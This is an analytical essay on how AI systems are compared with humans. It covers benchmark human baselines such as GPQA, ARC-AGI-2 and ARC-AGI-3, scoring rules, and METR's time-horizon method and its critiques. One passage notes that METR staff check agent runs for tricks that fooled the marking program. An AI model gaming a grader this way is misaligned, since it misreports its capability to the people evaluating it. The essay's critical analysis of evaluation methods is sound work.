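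One reply is that a comparison only has to be fair for the question it is meant to answer. A chess player who wants the best analysis of a position has no reason to care how many chips trained AlphaZero. Canaan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a machine's speed and wide view may be what its users want outside a game, and that unequal contests still have value, partly because researchers often later remove the inequalities.

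The reply is right about most of these matches, but it doesn't justify the claim Canaan and colleagues dispute, because human-level intelligence covers too much for any single game to test.

An evaluator also has to work out which conditions matter for the question, which proved difficult in StarCraft. To find out whether AlphaStar makes better decisions than people, an evaluator has to limit it to human speed. Korzekwa expected to find that speed easily from recorded games, but couldn't settle on a figure.

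A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that people can physically click as fast as AlphaStar did, but can't work out quickly enough what to click. If so, a limit on actions also removes part of AlphaStar's advantage in quick thinking, an advantage that nobody would call unfair in speed chess. Whether the limit makes the match fairer then depends on whether quick thinking is part of the skill being compared.

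## Question sets: which people set the human score

Unlike a chess match, a question set compares people and AI systems indirectly. The benchmark's makers give the questions to some people, average the results and draw that average as a horizontal line on a chart, labelled "human" or "expert". Developers then compare each new model with that line, often for years. On some tests, the line would be at least 30 points higher or lower if the makers had asked other people or counted success differently.

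### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has two human baselines. Its makers, David Rein and colleagues, wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web. They gave each question to specialists, who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject, and to skilled people from other fields. The non-specialists could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The specialists scored 65% and the non-specialists 34%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the best model of late 2023 scored 39%, which was above the non-specialists but far below the specialists.

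Leaving out clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their score to 74%. That correction makes sense for estimating what specialists know, but it favours people unless models' scores are corrected in the same way. A model that scored 70% would beat the specialists' uncorrected score but not their corrected one. Romero and colleagues put the experts' average at about 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller selection of the questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on it in December 2024.

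Margondai and colleagues are more cautious about a comparison with doctors. A system built by researchers linked to Microsoft diagnosed at least 80% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the rules kept them from searching the web or asking colleagues. Specialists allowed to do both would probably have done much better.

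### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The test taker must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, lists a human score of 98% for the original version and 100% for its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

This makes the second version look slightly easier for people, but it is harder. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% is what one person scored on 100 tasks. The 100% means for each task, at least two of the people who tried it, typically nine or ten, solved it at least in part. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% alone.

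The same group of people supports several other human scores:

| What counts as the human score on ARC-AGI-2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Average share of people who solved each item in the final test | 75% |
| Share of all recorded attempts that succeeded | 62% |
| Average on the 120 tasks used to rank models | 48–53% |

The 62% apparently covers every puzzle ARC Prize tried out, including the ones it later dropped. The study's 407 participants attempted about 33 items each, which comes to roughly the 13,405 attempts behind that figure. If so, dropping the puzzles that hardly anyone solved would explain part of the rise to 75%.

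Models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%, about the same as the average person's score on the ranking tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 68.8% in early 2026, and the forum post reports 85% for Gemini Deep Think. A chart that sets the human line at 100% still shows Deep Think well behind people, although it did far better than the average participant.

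The 100% line shows whether people can solve the puzzles at all, which matters to the test's makers. But it uses the best results of nine or ten attempts by different people. A comparable score for a model would count a puzzle as solved if at least two of ten runs solved it.

The rule also lets through some very hard puzzles by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that two or more will solve it. More than 300 candidate puzzles failed to get two solvers, so many were probably borderline.

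However, the average may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could and received $5 for each one they solved, so they had good reason to skip hard puzzles for easier ones.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the rules by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

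score on a level = (actions in the human baseline ÷ the system's actions)², with an upper limit.

ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player. Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 16 actions and the median player in 20. A system that needs 40 actions scores 16% against the second-best player and 25% against the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as a reason for the change, because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that good reasoning couldn't match. The new baseline and a higher limit on the score per level together raised scores by only about half a point, for both people and AI.

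The median covers only people who completed the level. In the results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished another, so the baseline for its last level comes from two people. When fewer than half the players complete a level, the median player among everyone who tried it doesn't finish.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to beat than a typical player, so the choice of people can't explain Astra's win.

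The conditions might explain some of it. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a limit of 20 minutes per game, with a hard stop at 30, and a $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many actions it took. People had no notepad, but Astra could keep notes. The software around the model also affected Astra's score, which was at most 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

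### When every answer has to be right

The scoring rule can change how AI systems compare with people as much as the choice of people can. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of reliability on very easy questions. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

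The five best of 18 models did very well or noticeably worse, depending on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| A single try at each question | 96–98% |
| At least one success in four tries | 100% |
| All four questions in a family right on every one of four tries | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The strictest rule requires 16 correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it passes a family with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The actual average is 86%, so the errors cluster in certain families. Most of the errors came from misreading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

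The rule in the middle row is close to the one behind the human 100% on ARC-AGI-2, because both allow failures as long as other attempts succeed. If an evaluator scored people by that rule and models by the strictest one, people would get higher scores even if the models were equally reliable.

People also make mistakes on easy questions, so 100% is the wrong human score to compare with the 86%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave three people 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate shapes in a picture. They scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. People with those error rates would also fail some families if they had to get 16 answers right. This would be hard to test properly, because a person remembers the question on the second try.

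Three people are too few to establish a difference of a few points, but they were enough for that visual test, where the best model scored 10.6%. The people in small samples can also be unusual. *VISTA* (2026) notes that the human score for the Baby Vision test comes from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose questions also worked against the models. They wrote questions that reviewers judged easy for people and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a model that scores 97% on such questions would probably do better on everyday ones. GPQA did something similar to people by looking for questions that non-specialists got wrong.

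Reliability matters most when a model has to get many steps right without supervision. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will fail a 23-step task slightly more often than it succeeds.

### A scale based on the world's population

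Romero and colleagues want to replace these separate human baselines with a single scale. They would rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it, and each model by the questions it can answer.

The method starts with tests that people have already taken. These include PISA, which countries give to 15-year-olds, TIMSS, which also covers younger pupils, and ICAR, a free test of reasoning. For each question, the method records the share of test takers who got it right. One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps and a formula, and 19% of the students answered it correctly.

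Few of the world's people are 15-year-old students, so Romero and colleagues next adjust that share. They give a language model the question, its answer, a description of the test takers and their success rate, and ask what percentage of all people would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They use five language models and 27 wordings of the request.

The adjusted share p then gives the question's level:

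L = −log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which the share of successful people falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that 50% of a student sample can answer has a level of 0.3. If the language model estimates that only 10% of the world's population could answer it, the level rises to 1. An AI system that answers it then gets credit for doing what one person in ten can do, instead of one in two.

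The last step is to find B for each ability. An existing set of rubrics rates questions from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and B was originally assumed to be 10 for all of them. Romero and colleagues compared those ratings with their population estimates and found a B of about 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task takes a competent person) and 5.1 for knowledge. About one person in 33,000 could then do a level-3 task on volume, compared with one in 133 on knowledge, so a chart that gave an AI system level 3 on both would not show this large difference. For comprehension, B was near 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

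Romero and colleagues tested the language models' adjustments on problems with known answers. They gave a model the results of one group of test takers, such as the women or the younger people, and had it predict the result for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

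On TIMSS, where the groups included countries with very different schools, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the group's own unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. Using the language models had made the estimates of question difficulty worse.

Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap. But even the ICAR result is weak support for estimates about the whole world. About three quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. Predicting that sample's average from part of it is much easier than predicting how eight billion people would do, most of whom have never taken a comparable test. Romero and colleagues say that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. It is also circular to use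 language models to estimate the human results against which people will then judge language models. Only testing representative samples could show how far off the estimates are.

Even an accurate world average would be the wrong baseline for many purposes. It would include babies and people with dementia, so it would be easier for AI to beat than the average for healthy, educated adults. A hospital considering a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know how well doctors do.

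### The dispute over people as the yardstick

Chollet argued in 2019 for measuring AI against people, though some researchers object to any such comparison. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. On this view, a test can compare people and machines fairly only if it controls for their knowledge. ARC therefore relies on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. ARC Prize adds that people are the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

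Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reply that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice most of what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, their example, is considered by many the best chess player ever, but he is good only compared with other people, and a program on an ordinary computer can beat him easily. A field that aims to match people may therefore set its goal too low and neglect useful tasks that nobody can do.

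Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have enough of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a human baseline becomes useless once every serious system is far above it, which is why chess programs now compete with one another. But they define their own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to fill in where humans are incapable. Checking the first half of that definition still requires measuring people. They also propose judging systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea and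 to what ARC-AGI-3 measures.

Romero and colleagues take a position in between. They use people to fix the units of the scale, much as the metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Once the units are fixed, anyone can place a group of people or an AI system on the scale. But the scale has an upper limit. With B = 10 and eight billion people, a question that exactly one person can answer has a level of 9.9. A question that nobody can answer has p = 0 and no finite level, so the scale can't rank the superhuman tasks that interest Goldfeder and colleagues.

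In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a test can be valid for people but not for machines, a problem that better samples and scales wouldn't solve. A test is valid if its score reflects the broader ability it is supposed to measure. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam probably has other abilities that a doctor needs, because people rarely pass by memory alone. A language model may pass because it saw similar questions in training or picked up on a pattern that the exam writers never noticed. An image classifier once learned to recognise skin cancer partly from the rulers in the photographs, as Mitchell recalls in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*.

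Mitchell's group looked for such shortcuts in a simpler version of ARC. They asked o3, two other models and a group of people to draw the grid and state the rule they had used. When the models drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In an earlier experiment, Mitchell and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet in a set of letter puzzles. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse.

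These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on both tests. The argument matters a great deal to anyone who uses a test score to predict how a system will handle other work, but less to someone who only needs the answers to one kind of question, for whom a shortcut that always works is good enough. Human scores are not fully valid either, since people failed to state the intended rule for about one in ten of the grids they got right.

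## Time horizons: human working time as the unit

The evaluator METR measures AI systems in human working time, whereas most tests use human performance only as a single reference point. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models, it grew from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to about a working week in November 2026.

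Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's time-horizon chart has helped build support for slowing AI development. If the people METR timed had worked twice as fast, every time horizon on the chart would be half as long.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced a set of 228 tasks in January 2026, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take up to 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

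METR first needs a human time for each task. Typically about four people make a timed attempt, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who passed. If one person passes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as a 2-hour task. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people passed, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

The baseliners are contractors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

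The agent then attempts each task six or eight times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for tricks that fooled the marking program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

Here t is the task's human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of passing. Each agent has its own fitted values of a and b. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. At p = 50%, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0.

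An invented agent with a = 6 and b = 0.75 has a 50% chance of success where 0.75 × log₂(t) = 6, so log₂(t) = 8 and t = 256 minutes. For an 80% chance, the odds must be 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (6 − 1.386) ÷ 0.75 = 6.15 and t is about 71 minutes. Each doubling of the human time roughly halves the odds of success. The formula gives this agent an 83% chance on a one-hour task and 34% on an eight-hour one.

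The calculation doesn't use the agent's own working time. Two agents that pass the same tasks get the same horizon, even if one finishes a task in ten minutes and the other takes two days. A horizon of 256 minutes therefore doesn't measure how long the agent works or whether it is faster than a person. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend on the company running the model and on the software around it.

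A system can pass some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed about a third every time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If a system's chance of passing a task depended only on how long the task takes people, about 60% of its sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Something other than length makes many of these tasks easy or impossible for a given system, so the horizon is a poor guide to any single task.

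### Results from 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a paper first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026, and a larger revision in November.

| Version | A leading model | Its 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | about 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days, since 2023 |
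| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 3.6 months |

The doubling times don't cover the same years, so the change in pace looks larger in the table than it is. When METR put the oldest models back into the January data, the doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months. The often-quoted figure of four months covers only the more recent models.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and a late-2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. Because the horizons of weak models fell and those of strong models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also switched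 to different software for running the agents, but that explained only a small part of the change.

By May 2026 the best models were passing so many of the tasks that METR labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. It is the source of the horizon of about a working week and the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

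This is near the top of what one well-placed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, Cotra, who has since joined METR, called that forecast much too conservative.

The update also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did badly at it. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both results concern the quality of the work, and nobody can convert them into hours. A model can have a week-long horizon on tasks that a program can mark and still fail completely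 at a task that only an expert can mark.

Human times are also harder to get for longer tasks. Timing four people on 31 week-long tasks would take almost 5,000 hours of paid work. Even in January, when the longest tasks took no more than 30 hours, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Faster people, failed attempts and averages

METR's baseliners are competent but new to each task. Someone who has worked on a program for years can fix a bug in it much faster than a contractor seeing it for the first time. METR accepts that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, and suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. An employer who would otherwise give the task to an experienced employee should assume a shorter horizon.

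Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, replied to several criticisms for METR in January 2026. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, but argues that applying the same conventions throughout mattered most. That is a good answer for measuring how quickly AI is improving, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an AI can do what a top engineer does in a day.

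METR excludes people who failed a task when it calculates the task's human time. Suppose one person passes after 1 hour, another passes after 2 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method would give the task a length of 1.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two passing times. But the third person would have needed more than 8 hours, and counting even 8 hours for them would raise the mean to 2.5.

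ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The correction makes AI look better because the tasks it passes turn out to be harder for people than METR assumed.

According to Kwa, METR left out failures because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This is a fair objection to counting every failure, since a contractor who quits because the work is dull tells us little about how long it takes. But METR's method also ignores contractors who work for a day and hand in a wrong answer, and those failures tell us a good deal. This probably makes METR's horizons somewhat too short, though perhaps by less than 28–47%.

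The type of average matters about as much. Kwa estimates that using ordinary means would increase METR's human times by about 25%.

The differences between individual people are larger. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging across several people cancels out much of this variation, but only if some are fast and others slow. ErnestScribbler calculates that if METR's baseliners as a group were slower or faster than the people a reader has in mind by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then be 1 hour 45 minutes or more than 9 hours.

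### Which errors change the trend

Errors of this kind have little effect on the doubling time. If METR had hired people who were half as fast, every human time would double, but the AI systems would still pass and fail the same tasks. Since log₂(2t) = log₂(t) + 1, the fit for each system would return the same b and a value of a that is larger by b. Every 50% horizon, which is 2 to the power a ÷ b, would therefore double, leaving the doubling time unchanged.

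Horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours for three successive models would become 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each would still be twice the one before, and the time between the models would be the same, so the line on METR's logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper.

The date on which AI reaches a given horizon does change. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by about five months, and even a tenfold error would shift it by only about 14 months.

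ErnestScribbler's results fit this reasoning. In every version of the reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

An error in the estimated human times changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger or smaller for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the 1-hour estimate is correct but the "16-hour" tasks actually take people 8 hours, there were only three doublings, of 5.3 months each. If they take 32 hours, there were five doublings of 3.2 months each.

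METR's estimates of task length could be wrong in both directions. METR counts only the people who pass a task, and those who pass a very hard one are likely to be better than those who pass an easy one. This would make the hardest tasks look too short, and AI would be improving faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners did the harder tasks and has asked METR for the data. Noise could have the opposite effect, because the largest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too large. Barry therefore thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR says, which would mean progress has been slower.

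Kwa replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error that grows with task length can't matter much. The arithmetic supports this for the long run. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and if the human times for the longest tasks are off by a factor of two, that adds or removes one doubling, or roughly 8%.

But the argument fails for the last year or two, when the best models moved through only the top few doublings. Kwa relays a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much AI progress sped up in 2025 because most of the long tasks have no human timings. The claim that horizons now double every four months or less depends on these tasks, whose lengths METR knows least about.

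### Twelve hours, or seven

A single horizon estimate can be very uncertain. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its horizon of about 12 hours was the longest of any model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry recalculated the estimate in several ways.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
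| Correct for random errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Pretend that Opus passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |

In the last row, better performance produces a shorter 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Under the formula, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time, but Opus occasionally failed one. The fit can only account for such failures with a smaller b, which flattens the whole curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. There were no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops to 9 hours while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

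About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. Most of the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than the previous model. Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon.

To correct for errors in the human times, Barry added more random errors, found that the horizon grew, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. The method is rough, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

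Barry points out that all three alternatives lie within METR's confidence interval. That is a reasonable defence of METR, which publishes the interval with every result, but a weaker defence of people who quote "12 hours" without the interval. Kwa says much the same, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the old one.

The future course of the curve is even less certain. METR found that exponential growth fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, Moss (2026) found that four different growth curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

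### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 by replacing log₂(t) with a curve, f, that can bend wherever the data require:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂(t)).

Each AI system has its own a, but all systems share b and f. The only condition on f is that longer tasks can't be easier than shorter ones.

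The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large one. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

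To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve to about four fifths of the task families at a time and used it to predict the results on the rest. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results, so this criticism affects the history of the trend more than the current horizons.

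Kwa had already written that a flexible curve would be better than METR's formula. METR hadn't used one, partly because it had too few tasks to fit one reliably and wanted an easily understood method. When Barry fitted a separate flexible curve to each system, the curves didn't predict better than a simpler version of METR's formula. Making all the systems share one curve appears to have solved the problem of too few tasks.

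Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability, the number a, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even though the minutes on its axis don't exactly measure human working time.

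They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than a day. In a flat stretch, horizons would rise quickly without much improvement in the models, and METR's usual chart wouldn't show why.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

Using a 50% success rate as the threshold for tasks of every length raises a different problem, because people don't always succeed either. If half of professionals fail a month-long task, an AI that passes it 50% of the time is already as good as they are. One proposal is to also fit a success curve to people and find the task length where the two curves cross, beyond which people succeed more often than the AI.

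Give the people's curve the constants A and B. The curves cross where

log₂(t) = (a − A) ÷ (b − B).

The invented agent from earlier has a = 6 and b = 0.75. If the people have A = 3 and B = 0.4, they pass 95% of one-minute tasks and 45% of 256-minute ones, and the curves cross at log₂(t) = 3 ÷ 0.35 = 8.6, or about 6 hours 20 minutes. If METR had hired more skilled people, with A = 4 and the same B, the crossing point would fall to 52 minutes, even though the agent hadn't changed.

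The result becomes even more unstable as the two slopes get closer. If a better agent has b = 0.5, its curve crosses the original group's at 2³⁰ minutes, or about 2,000 years. Once b falls to 0.4, the curves don't cross at any length above a minute, and the agent is ahead at all those lengths. This explains how an essay could be titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years.

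The proposal's author doesn't ask readers to believe such numbers, and agrees in a discussion of the essay that the horizons depend heavily on the human baselines and that METR needs better ones. The date at which AI catches up depends less on the baselines, and a stronger one moved it only from early to late 2026. The author's main conclusion is that METR's fixed 50% mark probably understates the rate of progress, because it requires the same reliability on long tasks as on short ones, while people become less reliable as tasks get longer.

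That conclusion seems right in principle, but METR's data are badly suited to measuring the human curve. If contractors often fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as Kwa says, their success rates understate what people can do, and the AI will appear to catch up earlier than it really does. METR can avoid much of this problem in its own measure by excluding failed attempts, but a human success curve has to include them.

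### The five fastest people on Project Euler

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied METR's formula to a much more select group of people. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems for people to solve with the help of a program. It records how long after publication each registered user first enters the right answer. For each of 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time.

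Holmes and Schmitt had a good reason for using only the five fastest solvers of each problem. The clock starts when the problem appears, so a person who solves it after three days may have worked for an hour or for three days. The fastest five probably began almost at once. But they may be different people for each problem, and they are the quickest of everyone who took part. Holmes and Schmitt say their human times are probably shorter than a wider group of strong solvers would need.

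The best models had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The difference could come from the choice of human baseline rather than from the model being worse at mathematics than at software. If a typical strong solver takes three times as long as the fastest five, a 4-hour horizon measured against the fastest five is equivalent to a 12-hour horizon measured against typical strong solvers.

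The best horizon on these problems doubled about every 75 days. By the argument above, timing only the fastest people could explain such a quick pace only if their lead over others changes with problem difficulty, which is possible. The older models had also attempted fewer of the problems, and the whole set was published in less than a year, so the figure describes a short period and is a weak basis for a forecast.

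The study also measured something that METR leaves out, which is how much work the AI does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines search for proofs less cleverly than people, so that their effort should grow faster than people's as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt counted the tokens that each model produced per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts, and fitted

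tokens = c × (human time)^k.

If Gowers is right, k should be above 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, including the strongest. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, which means the model uses only about 1.6 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people twice as long. The test's main weakness is that it includes only problems the model solved at least half the time, and Gowers's effect might show up mostly on the problems left out.

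### Other kinds of work

METR measured horizons in other fields in 2025. The horizons were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required the AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A claim such as "AI has a horizon of a week" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

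METR found roughly exponential growth in the other fields too, and presents this as support for the general trend. A critic writing on the AI news site Transformer objects that these results aren't independent confirmation, because in many of those fields nobody timed any people and the human times are guesses by whoever labelled the tasks, and because AI companies train their models hard for all of these tests. The objection about training seems more serious to me, since a constant error in the guesses wouldn't change the doubling time. Such training could make progress on every test look faster than progress on other work.

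In some fields, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR found this for questions about videos. OpenAI found that the price paid for a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa says the reason is still unclear.

A horizon means very little in such cases, because a small b makes it extremely sensitive to a. With b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, an agent passes 62% of one-minute tasks and has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. If a is 1 instead, the agent passes 73% of one-minute tasks and its horizon is 17 hours.

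Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR reports that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons at 80% reliability are far shorter for research work inside OpenAI and Google.

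METR doesn't claim that people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no marking errors. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Horizons also don't convert directly into time saved, because people have to write instructions, wait and check the output. METR has therefore run a separate trial with software developers.

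Human working time becomes unclear as a unit for very long tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. To count as long, a task must be a single piece of work in which each step depends on the last. But people seldom do months of such work alone, because they ask colleagues for help and a manager corrects them along the way. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets that help or one who gets none. Kwa says METR's tasks can't be used to answer this, because none of them involves going back and forth with another person.

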